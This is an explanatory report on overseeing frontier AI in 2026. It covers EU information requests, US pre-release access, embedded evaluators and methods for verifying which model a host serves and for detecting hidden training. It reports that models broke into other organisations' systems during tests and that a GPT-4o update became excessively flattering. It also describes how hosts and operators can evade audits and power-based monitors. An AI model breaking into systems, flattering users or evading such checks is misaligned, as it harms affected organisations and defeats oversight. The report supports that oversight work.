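Press accounts of the first formal requests are consistent, although their dates range from late August to early September 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and saw the process from their side, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent them on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed them in an interview that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The September date comes from a Commission statement of 1 September, which the news agency AFP reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

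The European Commission is usually reported to have sent information requests to more than 30 companies. A Commission spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's account suggests that this is the number asked about copyright, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen would not say which. She said the Commission had left some providers out because it was already in close dialogue with them, so a company that received no letter may still have been under scrutiny.

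According to Euractiv, the safety questions covered four subjects:

- how the developer protects its models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI
- how much access it gives to external evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The last of these concerns deployment directly, but it is a question about method. A developer could answer it fully by describing its classifiers and review teams, without disclosing how many users it had flagged or for what. The Commission would probably need to make a second, narrower request to get that information.

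In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, along with several unnamed Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She listed the same subjects as the August requests (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use), which suggests that she meant those, though she may have meant later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests to those break-ins. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

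The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, though the wording of Article 101 seems to allow a fine after the first request. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, as saying that the requests are necessary but not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

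The AI Office also needs staff to read the answers it receives. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. That summer, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36, while McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported 38 additional people. These figures probably count different things, but by any of them, the group that understands frontier models has about 40 people. If tens of models qualify as posing systemic risk, as observers expected in April, that leaves at most two people for each model.

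### Voluntary access in the United States

US oversight focuses on the weeks before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the government tests for, or what happens when it dislikes the result.

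The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and persistent critic of the president, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, based mainly on the sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said that the government had asked for this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch.

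The think tank concedes that none of these steps amounts to licensing by itself, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it was not in a strong position to do so just after a competitor had lost its two best models. "Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It describes the whole system less well, because the public evidence comes from two companies in one month. The arrangement is also worse for developers than a licence in one respect, because an applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. The think tank therefore wants Congress to add disclosure rules and judicial review.

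Like a compute threshold, the framework applies before release, so it does not cover later changes to the serving layer. The published order has no equivalent of Article 91 that would let regulators request information about those changes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private organisations invited in by the developers did some of the closest observation in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

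OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. That reason gets weaker with each more capable model. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

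METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No outsider could have found this by querying Claude, and an official could have learned it from a document request only if they knew to ask for those examples.

Even with access, METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Inspectors can examine a model's weights and reasoning and still be unable to tell what it would do in an untested situation. The AI Office would face the same problem even if it used every kind of access its regulation allows.

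METR also differs from a bank examiner, who works for the state, reports to it, and stays whether or not the bank is pleased. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and cannot order the company to do anything. Its findings could still help the AI Office decide what to ask. But the rule about recent contracts might make the Commission hesitate to appoint METR as an independent expert on Claude.

### Models that never leave the company

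An Article 91 request must specify what information the Commission wants. This is straightforward for ChatGPT, which anyone can try, but much harder for a model that only its developer's staff use. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders learn about a released model whether or not its developer cooperates, because users complain, researchers run tests and journalists write about the results. None of this happens with an internal model. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since oversight requires information that only oversight could compel.

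Internal models may also be riskier than released ones. They often have fewer safeguards, and they can have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or starting training runs. Developers adjust them continuously, with no release date to prompt repeat testing.

A regulator could learn something from a general question. For example, the Commission might ask each large developer to list every model it has trained above 10²⁵ FLOP, released or not, and to say what its staff use each one for. A developer that answered falsely would risk a fine. It is less certain that a developer would have to reply, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

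The Commission thinks the Act covers models kept in-house, and confirmed to Soares that the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that such models are out of scope. Kwon and Casper find support for this in the Act's wording, which covers systems put into service for a company's "own use" and exempts only those developed and used solely for scientific research and development.

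The narrower reading starts from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation, and its main concepts assume that a company has put something on the market or into service.

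The answer may well depend on what the model is doing. The Commission's reading looks stronger for a model that has been writing a company's production code for six months, because it would be odd to call that model a prototype. A model under test is a harder case. Andrš notes that OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. That description is close to the wording of the exclusion, even though the break-in damaged a real company. If the Commission fined OpenAI for withholding information about that model, the Court of Justice would probably have to decide.

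American state laws are clearer on scope but give officials little to check. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law passed in late 2025, both explicitly cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of it. Kwon and Casper found that neither law defines when use is "extensive" enough to count or provides for independent verification. New York requires developers to register themselves but not their internal systems. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and weights, but they would already need to know which company to ask.

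Employees are the most likely source of that knowledge. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations, and California protects certain employees who do the same. Officials who learned from a tip that a model exists and what it is for would know enough to write a specific request.

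## Checking which model is being served

An evaluation by the AI Office, or a pre-release test in the United States, applies to whichever model the company connected for it. It protects the public only if the public then gets the same model. Users see a model's name, but only the host knows which weights and settings produced a particular answer.

### What can change behind the name

A host can save money by compressing the weights, usually through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the hypothetical model of 100 billion weights from 200 gigabytes to 50, so it runs on fewer chips. The loss of quality is often hard to see. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while an 8-bit copy scored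 77.8%. The paper warns that compression could still affect a model's safety or introduce biases.

The host can also send some or all requests to a smaller or older model. Or it can keep the same weights and change the system prompt or the amount of reasoning, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Sometimes the developer retrains the model and keeps its name. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, so anyone who had tested GPT-4o in March had tested a different model. OpenAI found that the update had made the model excessively flattering and began to roll it back three days after the release.

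Many differences between the served model and the original are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of other companies that hosted its open-weight model Kimi K2. On rough measures of tool use, some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity to Moonshot's own version. One of the bugs that affected Claude in summer 2025 went undetected for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

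The worst discrepancies come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often for customers in countries that the developers do not serve. Academics had used them in 187 papers. The researchers audited 24 endpoints at three of these services, where an endpoint is an address through which software can reach one model. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which infers the model from its answers to chosen questions. The failure rate may not hold for the 14 unaudited services. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had already closed, so a regulator might be unable to find anyone to fine.

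### Comparing answers

The simplest check needs no permission from anyone. The regulator's staff put the same question many times to a copy of the model that they trust and to the public service, and then compare the answers. Suppose the approved model answers "A" 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute 60% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of queries needed on each side is roughly

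n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference (its power). Here n is about 350. If the host sends only a tenth of its traffic to the substitute, the public service still answers "A" 69% of the time, and n rises to about 33,000.

| Share of traffic sent to the substitute | How often the service answers "A" | Queries needed on each side |
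|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 350 |
| Half | 65% | 1,400 |
| A quarter | 67.5% | 5,400 |
| A tenth | 69% | 33,000 |
| A twentieth | 69.5% | 130,000 |

Halving the share roughly quadruples the work. The host would also probably notice if somebody asked the same question 33,000 times.

An auditor can learn more from each query by using the whole answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected an average of ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both a service and reference weights. Their test counts how often two answers have the same text in the same position. If answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other, the models probably differ. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%.

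They then audited 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change the answers. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team did not share its work with any of the companies before publication.

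This test is weak against a host that tries to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues found that it detected compressed copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, it did no better than chance when the substitute supplied only a fifth of the answers. Software that recognises writing style also did no better than chance at telling originals from compressed copies. Asking the model what it is reveals little more than its family and developer, and a one-line system prompt can often make a Mistral model identify itself as Llama.

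Honest hosts also make checking difficult, because they run the same weights with different settings. These include the temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each token), repetition penalties and the default system prompt, and hosts usually don't document them. An auditor who treats every difference in settings as cheating will accuse honest hosts.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a method that addresses this problem. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Unusual settings shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for any common shift. It then counts the answers that are still very improbable, because a substitute model leaves a few of these. An audit took 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and two to eight minutes on one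 chip. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution, and its false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints never exceeded 7%. After recalibration to tolerate the same range of honest settings, two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', caught none of the 10% substitutions tried.

Two hundred requests can replace 33,000 because a single answer can now be strong evidence. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are ones the approved model would almost never give. If the substitute gets a tenth of the traffic, one answer in 20 reveals the substitution, and 60 queries have about a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. Halving the substitute's share of traffic only doubles the number of queries needed.

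But *API-TAIL* never caught a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the Chinese model Qwen, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. Regulators would care about this case because a company that quietly kept an older version in service might escape detection. The auditor also needs the model's weights, which would require legal access for Claude or ChatGPT.

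*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test called IRIS that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The tester prompts the model for random numbers and strings. Language models are bad at producing these, and each deviates from randomness in its own way, so the outputs can help identify the model. Among pairs of commercial models that differed enough for the test to work, IRIS detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. When the substitute was a known model, IRIS could also estimate its share of traffic to within four percentage points.

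A regulator could apply IRIS to a closed model by collecting reference answers during an official evaluation. It would then have to decide how much difference to tolerate. The researchers compared 15 pairs of companies that served the same model and found differences in 14, apparently because of compression and low-level software. IRIS also doesn't aim to detect changes in temperature or reasoning effort, since they earn a reseller nothing extra when customers pay by the token. A regulator would want to know about both, because Ord's work on inference suggests a model's reasoning budget can matter as much as its weights.

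Outsiders sometimes have even less access than these tests require. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses the case where auditors cannot control the prompts or sampling, and uses only the reasoning summaries that hosted services display.

A host that recognises the auditor can defeat any of these methods. Cai and colleagues describe a host that spots known test questions and routes only those to the genuine model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which fine-tuning enabled a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. Auditors would do best to send ordinary-looking questions from ordinary accounts, and to keep sending them, since a host that passes one week could serve a different model the next.

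### Recomputing a sample of answers

With the weights and the host's help, a regulator can check individual answers. Rerunning a prompt on the same model often produces different text, so comparing the text is not a reliable check. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and the number of other requests in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with all deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers.

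Their method, Token-DiFR, checks the finished answer instead of generating a new one:

1. The host gives the verifier the prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the random seed, a number from which the software derives its "random" choices.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and answer together through its own copy of the weights. This takes a single pass, like the prefill phase, and processes tokens three to five times faster than generating them.
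3. At each position, the verifier works out which token the software should have picked with that seed.
4. If the host's token is different, the verifier measures how far its score fell short, and averages these gaps over many tokens.

When both sides ran the same model, more than 98% of tokens matched and most other gaps were small. A 4-bit copy produced larger gaps, and 300 tokens were enough to detect it almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as compressing the key-value cache, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the standard version of the test could not distinguish a small change in temperature from the noise between different types of chip.

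In the worked example, this would take far fewer queries. If a tenth of answers come from the substitute, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The verifier can judge each answer of 300 tokens or more separately if the substitute differs from the approved model at least as much as a 4-bit copy does. A few dozen answers from the host's logs would then be enough to flag a suspected substitution, and some more would be needed to rule out a false alarm. At a few dollars per million tokens, the computation would cost very little.

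The regulator may find it difficult to obtain what it needs for this check. It must have the weights, or send someone to work with them on the developer's premises. It also needs the exact text the model received, including the system prompt. If the sample comes from real traffic, somebody has to read users' conversations, and under zero data retention there are none to read. The regulator could send its own questions, but the host could treat those differently from users' questions.

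For open-weight models, outsiders can run a simpler version today. They ask the host for answers at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the seed does not matter. This would find honest mistakes, but a dishonest host could evade it by serving the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one the rest of the time.

A second method in the same paper, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal activity and can detect a 4-bit copy from two tokens. The host has to record the snapshots while the model runs. A matching snapshot shows that the right model processed the text, but the host could have written the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested their methods with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

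### Signed statements from the hardware

Attestation requires less trust in the host and more in the company that made the chip. Each recent Nvidia data-centre chip has a secret key fused into its hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, explains that the chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key. The chip then signs a report, and a remote verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to Nvidia. The main processor produces a similar report on the software it loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

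The Nvidia report identifies the chip's firmware and driver, but not the model. To establish which model is running, the attested software has to include in its own statement a hash of the weights, which is a short code that changes if even one weight changes. Cai and colleagues point out that verifiers would also need open-source serving software, so that they know what the measured code does, and a way to find the correct hash. A regulator that had tested a model could record the hash on the same day and would not have to keep the weights, which removes one of the main risks of inspecting them.

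This adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues found that the secure mode reduced total output by about 3% and delayed the first token by 16% when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model handled 64 simultaneous requests on one H100. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead below 7% for a model of that size and near zero for one with 70 billion parameters.

Hosts have to choose to offer attestation, though, and the largest have not. Ansari examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, and found that none provides it through the interface customers use to reach a model, although Google and Amazon both sell secure machines.

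Attesting one machine also does not verify any other, so a router could send every tenth request to an unattested machine. To prevent this, each answer would need a certificate linking it to the input, the weights and the secure hardware, but such certificates exist only in research. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's keys, which a government with enough resources could in principle compromise.

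### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a host prove which model it used without anyone having to trust a chip or see the weights. The host first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produce this output from this input. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, so the method suits closed models particularly well.

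Proofs have so far been too slow to use, though some estimates exaggerate how slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B with zkLLM, a system from 2024. They also cite an extrapolation to 18 days for 2,000 tokens, which assumes a separate pass for each token. *Sable* (2026), which presents a newer proof system, gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. At that rate, zkLLM could prove a single pass over about 2,000 tokens in 803 seconds. A host that waits until the answer is finished could presumably prove it all in one pass, so 803 seconds is probably the better estimate.

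*Sable* also reports on FlashProve, another system from 2026, which hides the weights and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token to produce a proof on an H100. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer from the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 28 seconds, compared with 25 minutes for zkLLM on an older chip. The H100 would generate the answer in about 0.2 seconds at 50% utilisation, so the proof would still need about 140 times as much computing time.

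Generating a proof for every answer would take too much computing to be practical. But if a regulator picked one answer in 10,000 to be proved after the host had sent it, the proofs would add only about 1.4% to the host's computing. The host would have to keep the inputs and outputs until the regulator had chosen.

Suitable hardware makes proofs much faster. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens with GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, took between 104 and 526 seconds on ordinary processors. Hosts could also use a weaker but faster proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to a record of the whole computation, then reveals the values along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for the zkLLM system. However, the faster method exposes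 some of the weights, and each check covers only part of the computation.

Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes, so it would not show what a filter did to the answer afterwards. The proof would help regulators only if they knew that the committed weights were the ones they had tested, so they would need to obtain the commitment during their own evaluation.

### What companies already have in place

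Ansari's taxonomy of September 2026 lists twenty mechanisms, including attestation and zero-knowledge proofs. It omits comparing or recomputing answers, although these are the only checks of model identity that an outsider can carry out today.

| | In commercial use | 2–3 years away | 5–10 years away | No technical basis yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (6) | Token counts per request; cache and reasoning-token counts; region of service; account identity | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active | | Power use per request |
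| Verification (7) | Signed tool calls; evaluation reports; logs of retrieved sources; visible reasoning | Attestation of secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs; a hardware certificate for each answer | |
| Enforcement (7) | Access control; output filters; geographic limits; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; sandboxes for tools; suspension and shutdown | | | |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are in commercial use, but those that could prove which weights produced an answer are all in the later columns. Companies count tokens because they charge for them, and limit requests to protect their servers. They have had much less reason to prove to outsiders which model they run.

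"In commercial use" is also a low standard, because a mechanism can meet it even if a regulator could not rely on the result. Evaluation reports meet it, for example, although no provider signs them in a way that would reveal tampering.

Ansari then rated each mechanism against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, at three levels of capability. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 were adequate against users with few resources, six against users of medium capability and three against the most capable users. Seventeen were inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, mainly because it can run its own servers, away from any platform that counts tokens or filters answers. The other three (attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) gave only partial protection. The rating for attestation assumes that providers will have introduced it.

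Ansari, the sole author, worked largely from company documentation saved in May 2026. A second rater agreed on the readiness of five of the seven mechanisms checked and was one step more cautious about the other two, but did not check the ratings of how well the mechanisms resist adversaries. The rating of zero-knowledge proofs may already be slightly pessimistic. Ansari describes their cost as orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. That is still true of proving every answer, but perhaps not of proving a small sample.

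### Telling training from inference

A regulator may also want to know whether chips a company has declared for serving users are secretly training a model. The company could be preparing new, untested weights or evading a limit on training. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update thousands of times, and this rhythm affects how much electricity the chips draw.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The weight-update step of training was especially easy to recognise.

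A probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked at the power use of the whole facility. Their method tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down, and needs only two meter readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways of hiding they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, training hidden this way needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same result.

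All the power data in that study came from simulations, so the figures may not hold in a real data centre with cooling systems and many customers. They are still more encouraging than the earlier paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which judged many such signals easy to fake, for instance by making training 20% slower so that it looks like inference.

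Regulators could also use measurements from inside the chip, if the operator cannot tamper with them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier trained on more than 1,400 records of such measurements. The records cover 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as inference or as something other than AI.

These methods may become less reliable as training and inference grow more alike. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), warns that classification works only while the two have distinct signatures. Developers already run a lot of inference to produce training data, and a power meter could not show whether the answers were going to customers or being used to train the next model. It also would not identify the model, since an approved model and a substitute of the same design would probably draw power in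 much the same way.

An operator could accept a cap on the speed of a group of chips' connection to the outside as evidence that the group is not part of a larger training run. Large training runs need very fast links between all their chips, whereas a group that serves text can manage with a slow outside connection. This method does not depend on reading a signal correctly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it one of the most effective options if governments needed verification soon, because the technology exists and inspectors would need little access. The cap would interfere with services that send images or video, and it would be weaker evidence if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

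## Restricting who may use a model

A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to a bank's security team and to someone trying to steal from the bank. Both might use the same weights that a regulator tested. The difference between users hardly matters during training, when only the developer's staff can use the model. Once the model is on sale, the host has to decide which customers to accept, and it may know little about them beyond what they entered in a form.

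### What an account shows

Hosts combine several checks, and each one establishes something fairly narrow.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read messages sent there | Who that is, and how many other accounts they have |
| Payment card | The payment went through | Whether the cardholder agreed to it, and who uses the account |
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection joined the internet | Where the user is, and their nationality and employer |
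| Date of birth on a form | What the user typed | The user's age |
| Passport or other identity document | The name and age of the person on it, and sometimes their nationality | Who uses the account later, and for what |
| Vetting of an organisation | Who the customer is and what it says it will do | What each of its employees does |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Internet addresses help somewhat in enforcing the first restriction. The second is harder to enforce because an internet address does not show who owns the customer.

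Regional blocks can also shut out approved users and fail to stop people in unsupported regions. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* warns that approved customers may lose access if they use a VPN, which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere and can make them appear to be in an unsupported country. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a virus researcher in a region where Claude is unavailable who reached it through rented servers in the United States and exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks.

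Age checks have a similar weakness, since a child can enter a false date of birth. Identity documents would be better evidence, but the host would have to collect them from millions of adults and still would not know who was using a shared device.

Nationality is harder still to check. When a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two Claude models, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Business customers had the same problem with their own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee or contractor might use a model indirectly, through an internal tool or a product that sends requests automatically.

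Anthropic asks for proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. This spares most customers the check, but a suspect account has already been using the model by the time the company asks.

Rate limits cap how much an account can use in a given period, and hosts usually set them higher for customers who pay more. When Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July, subscribers to Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans could spend up to 50% of their weekly limits on it. After 7 July they had to buy credits to use the model. Customers of the programming interface paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $50,000 plus the price of the prompts. Limits like these protect the host's servers and revenue. They hinder a student more than a company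 with a research budget, regardless of how either would use the answers.

### One set of weights, two kinds of customer

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, have the same weights. Fable is the public version. If its safety classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the service tells the user. The same happens with suspected distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, these switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data.

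Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to organisations that already had access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, mostly through Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber-defenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. By then the group had grown to several hundred organisations worldwide, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic also announced a small programme for biologists.

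| Customer | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|
| General public (Fable 5) | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers most of them |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | The full model answers | As for the public, apparently |
| Vetted biologists | Opus 4.8 answers | The full model answers |

All of these customers pay the same price per token, so a member of the public cannot get the unfiltered version by paying more. Anthropic also vets customers by field, so it can trust a laboratory with questions about viruses without trusting it with software exploits. AWS, the cloud company that resells both versions, described Mythos 5 in its launch announcement as the same model without the safety classifiers (AWS, 2026), whereas Anthropic says it has lifted the safeguards only in some areas.

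A compute threshold cannot distinguish Fable from Mythos, because one training run produced both. To assess the risk, a regulator would have to ask which customers get which filters and how Anthropic decides.

The case for vetting users is strongest when the same request could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins. The filters allowed most of their requests by design, because the compounds might become medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

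But both researchers were working on state-supported projects with largely medical aims. Checking that a laboratory exists would not have excluded them. Somebody would have had to judge the institution and the government behind it, which is an unusual task for a software company. Anthropic does consult the US government when it expands access to Mythos. After the June order, American organisations regained access first, with official approval, while international partners waited.

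Vetting also does not show what a customer does once it has access. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic to both versions.

### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

OpenAI's first release of GPT-5.6 was much narrower, a preview that began with around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

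OpenAI did not accept applications to join. It invited organisations that already had an account representative and excluded individual consumers and ChatGPT. It approved particular accounts on its programming interface and particular workspaces in Codex, its coding tool, and approval for one did not include the other. Membership of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's separate programme for security work, did not give customers access, even if they had completed its identity check.

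Accounts differ on who chose the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company told the government which partners were taking part. Axios reported that the government had approved their participation. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), which cites The Information, the administration was to approve customers case by case, under criteria that remained unclear. If officials only received a list, OpenAI made the choice itself, but if they approved each name, the government was choosing a private company's customers without published rules.

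A host with 20 customers can know every organisation that uses its model, but it may not know the individual users, because each approved company can have thousands of employees. The arrangement also lasted only about two weeks. According to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, the White House cleared a general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, which set the release for 9 July.

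OpenAI accepted the delay but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. This objection is reasonable against a permanent list of 20 companies but weaker against a short delay in which officials and outside testers look for problems. TechSpot reports that the administration wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile users had access.

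### False accounts and resale

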